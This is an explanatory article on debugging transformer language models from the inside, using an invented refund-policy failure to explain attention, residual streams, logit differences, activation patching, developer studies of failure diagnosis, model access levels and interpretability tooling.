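# Debugging language models from the inside: what activations and attention can show about failures

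## What happens inside a language model between the prompt and a wrong answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a prompt and computes a score for every token that could come next. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word, a number or a punctuation mark. Ordinary code then picks one token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. Chat assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots all produce their answers this way, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation.

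When a language model gives a wrong answer, its developer can inspect the prompt, the output, or the model's internal signals, which are the numbers the network computed in between. Unlike the model's parameters, which training fixed and which are the same for every prompt, these signals depend on the prompt. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are available for download, can record every internal signal. But a single answer can produce a billion of them, all unlabeled, and it is hard to tell which ones are relevant to the failure.

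### An invented failure

In this invented example, a customer asks a shop's support assistant how long the refund period lasts. The assistant consists of a model and a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" to mean the code that wraps around a model, builds its prompts and calls its tools. The harness searches the shop's documents and puts two pages into the prompt: the current policy, which allows refunds within 14 days, and an outdated one, which allowed 30. The model writes "You can get a refund within" and then "30".

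A log of that last step shows the model's scores for two candidate tokens, 6.0 for "30" and 4.6 for "14". (Assume that the model treats each number as one token.)

### From "within" to a list of scores

The number in the answer depends on what the model computes at the position of the token just before it, "within". The model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers), in a table that has one for each token in its vocabulary. The embedding had 512 numbers in the first transformer and has 4,096 in Gaperon, a more typical present-day model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies.

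The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. Researchers owe this way of describing a transformer largely to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Gaperon has 32 layers, and each makes two additions, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network:

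$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$. A layer can only add to the stream, but what it adds can cancel what earlier layers added. An activation is any vector that a part of the model computes for one token at one layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Without it, nothing at "within" could depend on either policy page. Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side, and each head computes three vectors at every position by multiplying the residual stream with three matrices of parameters: a query, a key and a value. The head then applies the formula that Vaswani and colleagues gave:

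$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, one row per position. The $\top$ transposes $K$, so $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Each query or key vector has $d_k$ entries, 64 in the original model. Vectors with more entries give larger dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large ones would leave almost no gradient for training, so they divided the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add to 1, by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Before this step, the model sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a share of zero, so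 a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens.

These shares are the attention weights. At "within", some head might give a weight of 0.6 to the "30" on the old page and 0.2 to the "14" on the new one. The head multiplies each position's value vector by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through one more matrix into the residual stream. The weight controls how much of a value vector gets through, but the effect on the answer also depends on what that vector contains. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit. Attention sinks, which are tokens that draw large weights whatever they mean, make the weights considerably harder to interpret.

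The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry (the original model set negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. The entries of the wide vector are the neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relays a useful comparison of this step to a memory, in which each neuron detects a pattern in the stream and adds a stored vector in proportion to how strongly it detects the pattern. A habit from training, such as "refund periods are usually 30 days", could enter here. Attention and feed-forward layers don't have strictly separate roles, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on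 model internals, describes attention as primarily routing information and feed-forward layers as often retrieving facts.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at "within" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The surrounding code then either takes the most probable token or samples, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

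A debugger (any tool that records these steps) could save the following. The amounts are for a 1,000-token prompt in a model with Gaperon's dimensions, assuming 32 heads per layer and a feed-forward network four times as wide as the stream.

| Step | What a debugger could record | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one vector per position | 4 million numbers |
| Residual stream | one vector per position after each layer | 131 million numbers |
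| Attention | one weight per head for each pair of positions | about 510 million weights |
| Feed-forward | one value per neuron, layer and position | about 520 million values |
| Logits | one score per vocabulary token at the last position | often over 100,000 scores |
| Sampling | the chosen token, the settings, the random seed | a handful |

### What a gap of 1.4 means

As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, adding 1 to every logit would leave every probability unchanged, so a developer can learn very little from a single logit. The logit difference, which is one candidate's score minus another's, is more informative. In the refund case it is 6.0 − 4.6 = 1.4 in favour of "30" over the contrast token, which is the correct answer, "14". Softmax exponentiates both logits and divides the results by the same total, so the odds between the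 two tokens are $e^{1.4}$, or about 4 to 1. If no other token had an appreciable share, "30" would have a probability of about 80% and "14" about 20%.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than the alternatives, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it too. One reason is that the subtraction cancels anything that raises both candidates equally, such as parts of the model that only promote "some number of days". Another is that probabilities distort the size of an effect. Suppose a component adds 1.4 to the logit of "14", raising its probability from 20% to 50%. A further 1.4 raises it to 80%, another to 94%, and one more to only 98.5%, although each addition to the logit is the same size. The measure can also mislead, because the gap shrinks when something lowers the logit of "30" without raising that of "14", so it is worth looking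 at the two logits separately as well.

The logit difference also splits into parts. The final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, so Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as the total of the contributions from every head, every feed-forward layer and the original embedding. The rescaling before the unembedding needs care, but one can treat it as a fixed factor for a given prompt. In the refund case, the heads that carry over the old page might contribute +2.1 towards "30", those that carry over the current page −1.5, and the feed-forward layers +0.8, for a total of +1.4. A second model could reach the same total with +0.4, −0.6 and +1.6, even though the old page hardly matters in it. These figures include only direct contributions. The feed-forward layers may add their +0.8 because of something a head wrote ten layers earlier.

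### Four candidate causes

Someone who sees only the answer "30" can think of at least four explanations.

The outdated page may have caused the error simply by being in the model's context. Had the harness's search left it out, the context would have contained only the current policy. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured this effect in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, 70 of them from online platforms' policies, and tested models on questions they had answered correctly without any document. Given one outdated document and no instruction to trust it, Llama answered 30% of these questions wrong and Qwen 37%. When the models were told to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.

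Their models saw one document at a time, whereas the shop's assistant was also given the correct page. A second possibility is therefore that the assistant gave the current page too little weight. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes a model that often repeats an outdated fact even when the correction is in the same context. The pages may also have given the assistant little basis for choosing between them. In a further experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the date at which they posed the question. Dates alone made a small difference, but when the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

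A habit from training may also have overridden both pages. Thirty days is a common refund period, and it presumably appeared in many shops' terms in the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the fact. On questions about capitals, the models gave the memorised answer about 30% of the time on average, and larger models did so more often. Rewording the question could change that share by up to 95 percentage points in the same model, which is a reason to be wary of calling a model "context-following" or "stubborn". A model can also hold two versions of a fact in memory. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents models that prefer the older version even though they can be prompted to give the newer one. In those cases, putting a date before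 the question produced the newer fact 61–81% of the time. That could apply to the shop only if its policies were in the training data.

The last possible cause is chance in sampling. If the logits had been reversed, with "14" ahead by 1.4, sampling would still have produced "30" about one time in five. In the refund case, the log shows that "30" was the more probable token, which rules out an unlucky draw at this step. But an unlucky draw earlier in the sentence could still have led the model into a phrase from the old page.

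The first three can also combine, and part of the model may have worked properly throughout. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that outweigh sound ones. Similarly, the heads that carry "14" to the end of the sentence may be working correctly but contributing too little to the final sum to outweigh other parts of the model.

### Signals, causes and good stories

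Suppose the developer collects a hundred wrong refund answers and finds that the same head put a large weight on the outdated page every time. That head may have pushed the answer to "30". Or it may put a large weight on whichever page comes first, which is usually the outdated one, and add next to nothing to either logit. The recorded weights would look the same in both cases. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, share the view of most researchers that observing attention weights or activations yields correlations, and that showing a part drives the output requires an intervention, meaning a change to that part.

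Ahmed and colleagues paired prompts that contained the same document, one dated before the document expired and one dated after. They then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, at the position of the prompt's date. This shifted the preference between the old and new answers by 23.08 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and by 7.82 in Llama-3.1-70B. Patching at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, shifted it by 0.04 and 0.03. The test covered at most 20 items per model, all of which already showed the expected preferences, so it demonstrates a cause in cases where the model handled the date correctly but does not show why other cases fail.

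Another risk is trusting an explanation only because it sounds right. If someone asks the shop's assistant why it answered "30", it will probably reply that the returns policy allows 30 days. That reply would sound just as convincing if the model had ignored both pages. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model computed.

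They therefore conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also exclude the correct answers from such tests, since explanations have to work equally well for right and wrong outputs. This is hard to do when debugging, because the developer knows that "14" was right and is looking for a story about what went wrong.

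A test of an explanation is useful only if the explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an existing test that scrambles the model's parameters. If the explanation method still gives the same result, it was never explaining the model. Passing one such test is weak evidence, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be perfectly faithful and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. This seems a sensible standard for debugging, where an explanation has to be faithful enough to act on for the kind of prompt being studied.

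Even a faithful account of one answer may explain little about the answer the next customer gets. Barez and colleagues distinguish research that traces the computation behind a single query from research that looks for the parts of a model behind a capability and tests them on a whole dataset of queries. The first kind suits a developer with one angry customer, but a developer who sees "30" in a fifth of all refund chats needs the second. Going from the first to the second requires more prompts because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching results hold only for the range of prompts tested. The chats that go wrong may not share one cause, given how much wording alone changed the results of Fouilhé and colleagues.

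### Why there is no stack trace

When an ordinary program crashes, the developer gets a stack trace: the chain of function calls in progress at the moment of failure, each with its name and line number. A transformer offers nothing that corresponds to it. For one thing, there is no moment of failure. The arithmetic that led to "30" ran without error, and the answer is wrong only by comparison with a policy that exists outside the model. A list of the parts that ran would not help either. In a standard transformer every layer and every head runs for every token in the same order, so the list for "30" would be the same as the list for "14". (Some newer designs run only a selection of their feed-forward blocks for each token, which makes the lists differ a little.)

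The parts also lack meaningful names like the ones programmers give functions. Nobody chose what neuron 2,310 in layer 17 responds to, and Barez and colleagues describe how single neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. The individual numbers in the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because nothing in the design ties a meaning to any one of them, and a concept may lie along a direction that mixes thousands of them. Researchers can label such directions afterwards, but the labels are hypotheses. The 1.4 is also a sum over more than a thousand heads and 32 feed-forward layers, and there may be no single component responsible for it.

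The harness, however, is ordinary code. Its log can show which search it ran, which pages came back and their dates. In the refund case, a developer should read that log before examining the model's internals.

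## What do developers say they need when a model fails?

Four small studies, with 60 participants in total, and a larger one at Microsoft give some idea of how developers investigate failures. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, but for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, Beekman (2026) watched eight practitioners at work.

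### Eight people and an unfamiliar toolkit

Beekman borrows his vocabulary from medicine. A symptom is something wrong that anyone can see in the output, such as a refund period of 30 days. A sign takes some instrument to detect. Examples are an attribution score that falls mostly on the outdated page and an answer that changes when someone rewords the question. A failure pattern is a combination of symptoms and signs that recurs across cases and suggests an explanation, such as the assistant relying on whichever page comes first. Beekman treats a failure pattern as a hypothesis, not a root cause, and gives no fixed rules for getting from a symptom to a pattern. The scheme focuses on the model, so it doesn't try to cover every fault in the surrounding system, such as a search that returns an outdated page.

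Beekman built a toolkit of 13 methods around this scheme. Ten were benchmarks or behavioural tests, and three were token attribution methods, which score how much each input token contributed to the output. The toolkit had no viewer for attention maps or activations. The participants, mostly machine-learning engineers and researchers, each had about an hour, half of it hands-on. They imagined they were building a search system for university students. Four examined a model that summarises academic papers, and four examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that simplifies them. Beekman planted no bug for them to find and asked them to think aloud while they explored.

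Seven of the eight developers began with a baseline run to see how the model normally behaved before they tuned anything or tried a diagnostic method. Five of these said they started with a few examples and moved to the full dataset only once the outputs looked plausible. Some also checked the data for encoding errors and stray symbols.

All the participants used more than one kind of evidence. They read outputs, checked whether the scores agreed with what they had read, and turned to other methods when they were still unsure. One data scientist combined language tests, sample outputs and SHAP, an attribution method, and concluded that the model handled meaning poorly and was more or less guessing. SHAP served as confirmation, and this is the clearest case in the thesis of attribution contributing to a diagnosis. But no bug had been planted, so there is no way to tell whether the diagnosis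 was right.

Comparing runs mattered to nearly all participants, and six described setting runs side by side to see whether a new prompt or setting had made a difference. Several wanted more support for comparison than the toolkit offered. One had found a particularly bad output and wanted to change the prompt and rerun only that example, but the toolkit could only rerun everything. Participants also expected to be able to label individual outputs with what had gone wrong, and were surprised that they could label only whole runs.

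Six of the eight participants needed outside help with an unfamiliar metric or chart, and one said they would paste the results into a language model and ask what they meant. Looking up a definition often didn't help much, because it didn't explain what to do about a bad score. The toolkit also supported iteration poorly, and no participant got through a full cycle of testing an idea and revising it. It ran only one job at a time, so several people cancelled long jobs to save time for something else.

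Participants had half an hour with an unfamiliar prototype, which would slow anyone down, and the two models were tiny by current standards. Beekman designed the toolkit, ran the study, did most of the analysis and recruited participants through his supervisors' contacts. The complaints about waiting and missing buttons may therefore apply mainly to this prototype. The trouble with interpretation is harder to dismiss, because people who knew what a number measured still didn't know what to do with it.

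### Results that nobody can act on

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, found much the same trouble with real products. In interviews between February and May 2025, 17 of 19 people described collecting evaluation results that they could not turn into improvements, which the paper calls the results-actionability gap. The interviewees worked on things like clinical transcription, legal research and voice control for cars, and most used existing models through an API (an interface for sending prompts to a model on someone else's servers).

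Failures are hard to trace partly because feedback is vague. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this, but the cause could have been the prompt's tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Even a precise score is hard to trace to a component. One interviewee's team measured groundedness, or whether the retrieved documents support an answer. When the interviewee asked what the team would do if the score were 0.5, the best answer was to watch for trends. Another interviewee had found that the fault could lie in a combination of six things and not in the model call itself. Some teams started again from scratch, and others released products with faults they knew about.

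Internal signals could help with the second cause, but only if the fault involves the model. A team can't use them to learn what a tester meant by "patronising". Some teams also lack good ways to evaluate answers, and they need to tell good answers from bad ones reliably before they compare the activations behind them. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) studied teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. As van der Maden and colleagues summarise its results, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc.

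Van der Maden and colleagues argue that teams can narrow the gap without any new tools. They recommend that a team write down, for each component, the most likely failure, how it would notice it and what it could adjust. The team should also change one thing at a time and record what it has tried. This is a serious alternative to looking inside the model. In the refund case, a developer could remove the outdated page and ask again, which would take about a minute and probably teach them more than an afternoon of studying attention maps.

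But changing one component at a time will miss a fault that goes away only when two components change together. Six components with two settings each allow 64 combinations, and this method tests only six of the 63 besides the failing one. Each change also needs many reruns if the system fails at random. One interviewee described a system that worked "two times in five", so a change that does nothing would look like a fix in 40% of single reruns.

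The logit difference is useful here because, for a given prompt and the same preceding tokens, it doesn't depend on which token the sampler draws. It can also show partial progress. If a new prompt cuts the gap in favour of "30" from 1.4 to 0.6, the assistant will still usually say "30", but the developer can see that the change helped. This seems a good reason to want an internal signal, although none of the interviewees quoted in the paper asks for one.

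### What people use now

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a count of which signals people use. It reports interviews, held between December 2023 and September 2024, with 15 people who worked on explaining language models, ten in industry and five at universities. Eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, and everyone had used at least one of the two. Both methods change words in the input and measure how the prediction changes, so they need the model's output scores but not its activations or attention weights. Six had used gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to each input token. Only one is on record as using an attention-based method.

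Eleven of the 15 interviewees said their methods did not meet their goals. The interviewees had no agreed way to check an explanation and no benchmark for comparing methods. The methods also needed a lot of memory and time, sometimes too much for large models, and some of the software no longer had a maintainer.

The interviewees said a useful explanation should reflect what the model does, be easy to understand and help with debugging, for instance by pointing to the data behind wrong decisions. The first two wishes can conflict. A faithful account of why the assistant wrote "30" may involve hundreds of attention heads, and simplifying it may leave out the heads that mattered. How much detail to drop depends on the reader. Three highlighted words may satisfy a client, but a developer needs to know how those words affected the output. Most of the interviewees wanted explanations mainly to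 justify outputs to users, clients or regulators, and only some named debugging as a goal.

Most of the uses they described were also classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs. A classifier gives one label per text, so there is one prediction to explain, but a chat assistant makes a new prediction for every token, and it's often unclear which one was wrong. The popularity of SHAP and LIME in this group is therefore weak evidence about what would suit someone debugging an assistant.

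Experience may not solve the problem of interpretation. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) covered 18 practitioners who worked with text data at one large technology company. Their tasks were very different, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods. Based on a follow-up in which seven practitioners tried out early design ideas, the paper describes even self-declared experts as "perpetual intermediates" who could benefit from regular instruction while they work. Beekman's participants, two to three years later, fit this description fairly well.

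### Nobody asked them to choose

The researchers in these studies never asked developers to choose between activations, attention maps, logits and other signals. They observed or heard that developers run baselines, read outputs, compare runs, use SHAP and LIME, and often don't know what to do with the results. We can only infer that internal signals would help these developers, and it takes a further inference to say that one kind would help more than another.

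The interviews by Dhaini and colleagues found low use of attention but don't establish the reason. People may distrust attention weights, or they may never have had a convenient tool for viewing them. SHAP may be popular because it's good or because it's easy to install. Beekman couldn't separate these explanations either, because his toolkit didn't display attention or activations. One of his participants expressed a general preference for established methods that run reliably over new ones that only a specialist can use. That counts somewhat against the more experimental ways of reading activations, but it's one person's opinion.

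A better study would plant a known fault in a system, give different groups of developers different signals, and measure how often and how quickly each group found the fault. One group should get only the inputs, the outputs and the harness log. Without that group, the study could show which internal signal was best but not whether any of them improved on the inputs, outputs and log alone.

### Four requirements for a signal

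Even so, the findings support four requirements for any signal in a debugger. The signal should locate the fault, allow comparison with a good run, come with some measure of its reliability, and suggest what to do next.

Knowing where a failure arises is useful only if it points to something the developer can change. The people in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues wanted to know whether to blame the prompt, the retrieval or the model. They could not have learned that from a report that neuron 2,310 in layer 17 was unusually active. Splitting the logit gap of 1.4 into contributions from each component would be more useful. If most of the push towards "30" comes from the heads that carry over information from the outdated page, the developer should start by removing that page. If most of it comes from the feed-forward layers, removing the page might change little. The developer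 would still need to test either explanation, but would know which to test first.

The evidence is strongest for comparison, because most of Beekman's participants relied on it without prompting. For the shop, a good run could be a chat in which the assistant correctly answered "14". If a head gives the outdated page a weight of 0.6 in both the good and bad chats, that weight alone does not explain the difference. The two prompts should be as similar as possible, because differently worded questions will produce different activations almost everywhere, and most of those differences will have nothing to do with refunds. It would be better to take one failing prompt and change only the date or the order of the pages.

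Reliability matters because people tend to believe charts. Beekman cites work by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists could trust the output of explanation tools too much and misread their visualisations. To guard against this, a debugger should report how often a signal appears in good runs as well as in bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 refund chats go wrong, and strong attention to the old page appears in 18 of those 20 and in 16 of the 80 correct chats. The signal appears in 90% of the failures, but only 18 of the 34 chats with the signal are failures, or about 53%. Even a much higher percentage would show only a correlation.

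Developers complain about results they can't act on, so they need tools to suggest an action. Beekman recommends that tools explain their outputs, warn about the limits of each method and propose next steps. He also notes that the guidance already in his toolkit went unused or wasn't enough, so more help pages probably won't solve the problem. Another test, such as "remove this page and ask again", is usually a more defensible suggestion than a repair, because finding a cause doesn't guarantee that anyone can fix it. A confident suggestion based on an unreliable signal could be worse than none, because it would send the developer to work on the wrong component.

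Speed matters too, although it is a requirement for the whole tool more than for what a signal reveals. An accurate tool doesn't help if people cancel its jobs because they take too long.

### Who is doing the debugging?

A signal that helps one developer can be useless to another, because developers differ in what they can change. Application builders put an existing model into a product, fine-tuners train an existing model further on their own examples, and model makers train models from scratch.

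| Developer | What they can change | What they would need to learn from a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Application builder | prompt, documents, search, sampling settings, choice of model | which of these to change first |
| Fine-tuner | training examples and settings, plus most of the above | whether their own training introduced the fault, and through which examples |
| Model maker | training data, training method, architecture | whether the fault recurs across many tasks, and what in the model or its training produces it |

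Only the first row has much direct evidence behind it. The other two are inferred mainly from what each group can do. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited people who build on existing models and excluded those who do fundamental model research. Dhaini and colleagues don't report separately on people who fine-tune models, though the wish to find the data behind wrong decisions makes most sense for someone who can change that data.

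A fine-tuner can use the original model as a baseline. If the original model answers "14" and the fine-tuned one answers "30" to the same prompt, the fine-tuner can compare the two at every layer on that prompt, then search the training examples for shops with a 30-day policy. An application builder has no such pair of models, but can delete the old page or state in the prompt when it expired. A model maker won't care much about one shop's refunds, but would care if the model also preferred outdated documents in medicine and law. Knowing which head or neuron is involved could help model makers, because they can study it and retrain the model.

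Application builders are probably the largest of the three groups, and they are the least likely to see inside the model, since many use it only through an API.

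## Which internal signals can tools show, and who can get them?

The internal signals a developer can see depend mainly on who runs the model. A provider's server computes every activation and attention weight behind an answer, but it normally returns only the text, sometimes with a few token probabilities.

| Access | What a developer can see | What that allows in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
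| Text only | prompt, answer, harness log | remove a page, ask again, count the answers |
| Token probabilities | also the probabilities of the top few candidate tokens | measure the gap between "30" and "14" |
| Open-weight model | every internal signal | split the gap among heads and layers, change activations |
| Privileged access inside a laboratory | internals of a closed model, within agreed limits | the same for a closed model, and perhaps a search for when in training the fault appeared |

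### Measuring the gap from outside

A developer who can see only the model's text can still roughly estimate the logit difference. Some APIs let the developer write the start of the answer, here "You can get a refund within", and have the model continue it. Suppose the developer samples 100 continuations from the model's own probabilities and gets "30" 80 times and "14" 20 times. The estimated gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. With only 100 samples, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.9 to 1.9.

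An API that returns token probabilities gives the gap from a single call, as the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}_{30}-\text{logit}_{14}=\ln p_{30}-\ln p_{14}=\ln 0.8-\ln 0.2\approx 1.4$$

This works only if "14" is on the list the API returns. In 2025, OpenAI's API listed up to 20 candidates per token for some models but none for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's API listed none. A developer who wants this signal should check a model's documentation before choosing it.

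*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes commercial APIs as giving no access to activations or gradients. Laboratories still make special arrangements with outside researchers, which suggests that this hasn't changed much.

### Open weights and privileged access

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their frontier models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba as publishing weights only for less capable models.

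Hardware limits who can run large models. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB of memory for its parameters alone at 16 bits each, more than most single GPUs (the processors that run these models) can hold. *NNsight and NDIF* puts the requirement for a 530-billion-parameter model at about 1 TB. The paper presents NDIF, a shared service that hosts large open models and runs researchers' experiments on them remotely.

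A shop that uses a closed model could rerun its failing prompt on an open one. If the open model also answers "30", the developer can find out why, but the cause may be different in the closed model.

Open weights also don't include the training data, which a fine-tuner or model maker may need more than activations. Ai2, a research institute, publishes its data and training code along with its models. In September 2026, it described how the interpretability company Goodfire used these to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes.

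Goodfire is also the clearest example of privileged access. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to passages reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse model internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Depending on the assessment, the outside teams can also get model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training data, and talk with OpenAI's staff.

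Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged, and that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. This may help with debugging because those researchers can retrain the model, but it doesn't help an outside developer whose model gives a wrong answer about refunds. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave an individual, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access in 2024.

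### What the tools display

*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) was an interactive tool for GPT-2 that translated the updates from feed-forward layers into words from the model's vocabulary. Users could see which words each layer promoted on the way to a prediction, then strengthen or weaken a few of the vectors responsible and watch the output change.

Two years later, a team at OpenAI released *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024). It let a user ask why a model output token A instead of token B, which is the question in the refund case, or why an attention head attended to a given token. The tool picked out the neurons, heads and sparse autoencoder features that contributed, showed a machine-written explanation of what activates each one, and traced the connections between them. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation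 as a sum of a few dictionary items, or features.) But it was for small models, and its demonstrations used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The example task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", is much simpler than that of a support assistant with two policy pages in its prompt.

Most current tools each do one part of this job. Attention viewers such as BertViz draw lines or a grid between tokens, with stronger colours for larger weights. These viewers need the complete attention weights, so the user has to run an open model with attention code that keeps those weights.

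TransformerLens and NNsight are programming libraries for open models. TransformerLens loads a model's parameters into its own version of the transformer, with a named recording point at every step. NNsight wraps the model's original code and lets the user specify which values to save or overwrite. Either could record the residual stream at "within" or replace it with the one from a chat that ended in "14". They are the most flexible tools available, but the user must know which values to look at.

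Neuronpedia, a public feature browser, has a page for each feature of the open models it covers, with a short label and the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Users can also enter new text and see which features respond. Someone first has to train a sparse autoencoder for each model, so a browser for one Llama model is useful for another company's fine-tuned version only if the features carry over. Goodfire offered a similar service through its Ember API, which covered Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B at launch.

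Clarity, a chat product from Guide Labs, comes closest to a tool a non-specialist could use. According to *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), a user can click on a chunk of the answer to see the concepts the model used to generate it and the most similar passages in the training data. The user can then amplify or suppress a concept and compare the new answer with the old one. In one demonstration, the model described a computer scientist in male terms, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral.

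That is a single example, and similarity to a training passage doesn't show that the passage caused the answer. Clarity also works only with Steerling-8B, a model Guide Labs trained to be interpretable from the start, and access is by invitation. When Clarity launched in June 2026, it couldn't yet link an answer to parts of the prompt. The shop's developer needs that link most, to find out whether "30" came from the outdated page.

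### Why fast inference gets in the way

Most of these tools work on a model that one person runs slowly, one prompt at a time. Companies that serve many customers use inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, and the methods that make these engines fast also make internal signals hard to record. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), the standard vLLM package offers no way to read or change attention weights or activations. The paper presents a plug-in that adds this access.

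Attention is the hardest signal to get because the engine never stores it. FlashAttention, the usual method, works through the earlier tokens in blocks small enough for the GPU's fast on-chip memory. For each block, it exponentiates the scores, multiplies them with the value vectors, adds the products to a running result, and discards the scores. It also keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores and divides the result by this total at the end. The final attention weights can't be computed until the last block completes the total, and by then the earlier scores are gone.

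*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a way to save only the large attention weights. The method processes tokens in blocks and computes each token's share of the total so far. That share can only fall as more tokens are added, so the method can safely drop any token whose share is already below a threshold and recheck the others at the end. For example, if the first block contains two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27. When a third token with a score of 0 is added, the shares become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights in a row add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.01 the method keeps at most 100 per row, however long the prompt.

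On prompts of 16,000 tokens, this increased the time between output tokens by 4.9%, while recomputing the attention weights separately increased it by 22.7%. The log still omits the small weights, so a head that spreads its attention thinly over a whole policy page could be missing from it entirely.

Large models also run on several GPUs, usually with tensor parallelism, where each GPU holds a slice of every layer's parameters and computes part of the result. A tool that records at the wrong moment gets partial vectors, or identical copies from every GPU. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, on eight GPUs. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording the residual stream just after each layer's feed-forward addition, when the GPUs had already merged their partial results.

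Caching also causes gaps in recordings. An engine keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it needs to process only the newest token at each step. A recorder switched on halfway through an answer therefore misses the activations from before that point. Many engines also share cached work between requests that start with the same text, such as the shop's standing instructions, so the engine may have computed the activations for those instructions during an earlier customer's request.

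The engine also packs tokens from many customers into one batch and cuts long prompts into chunks. Goodfire had to write code that sorted the activations back into separate documents and matched each activation to its token. A mistake in this code could mislead someone debugging the model, because it would show them a normal-looking activation from another customer's prompt.

### How much recording slows a model down

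The research libraries are slow mainly because they interrupt the GPU. Engines record a fixed sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and then launch the whole sequence without involving the main processor. Python code in the middle of a model breaks up this sequence. Blum and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a vector to one layer's activations while the model ran. Compared with plain vLLM, the time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. It rose by 1.2% with their own system, which compiles the extra step into the GPU's sequence.

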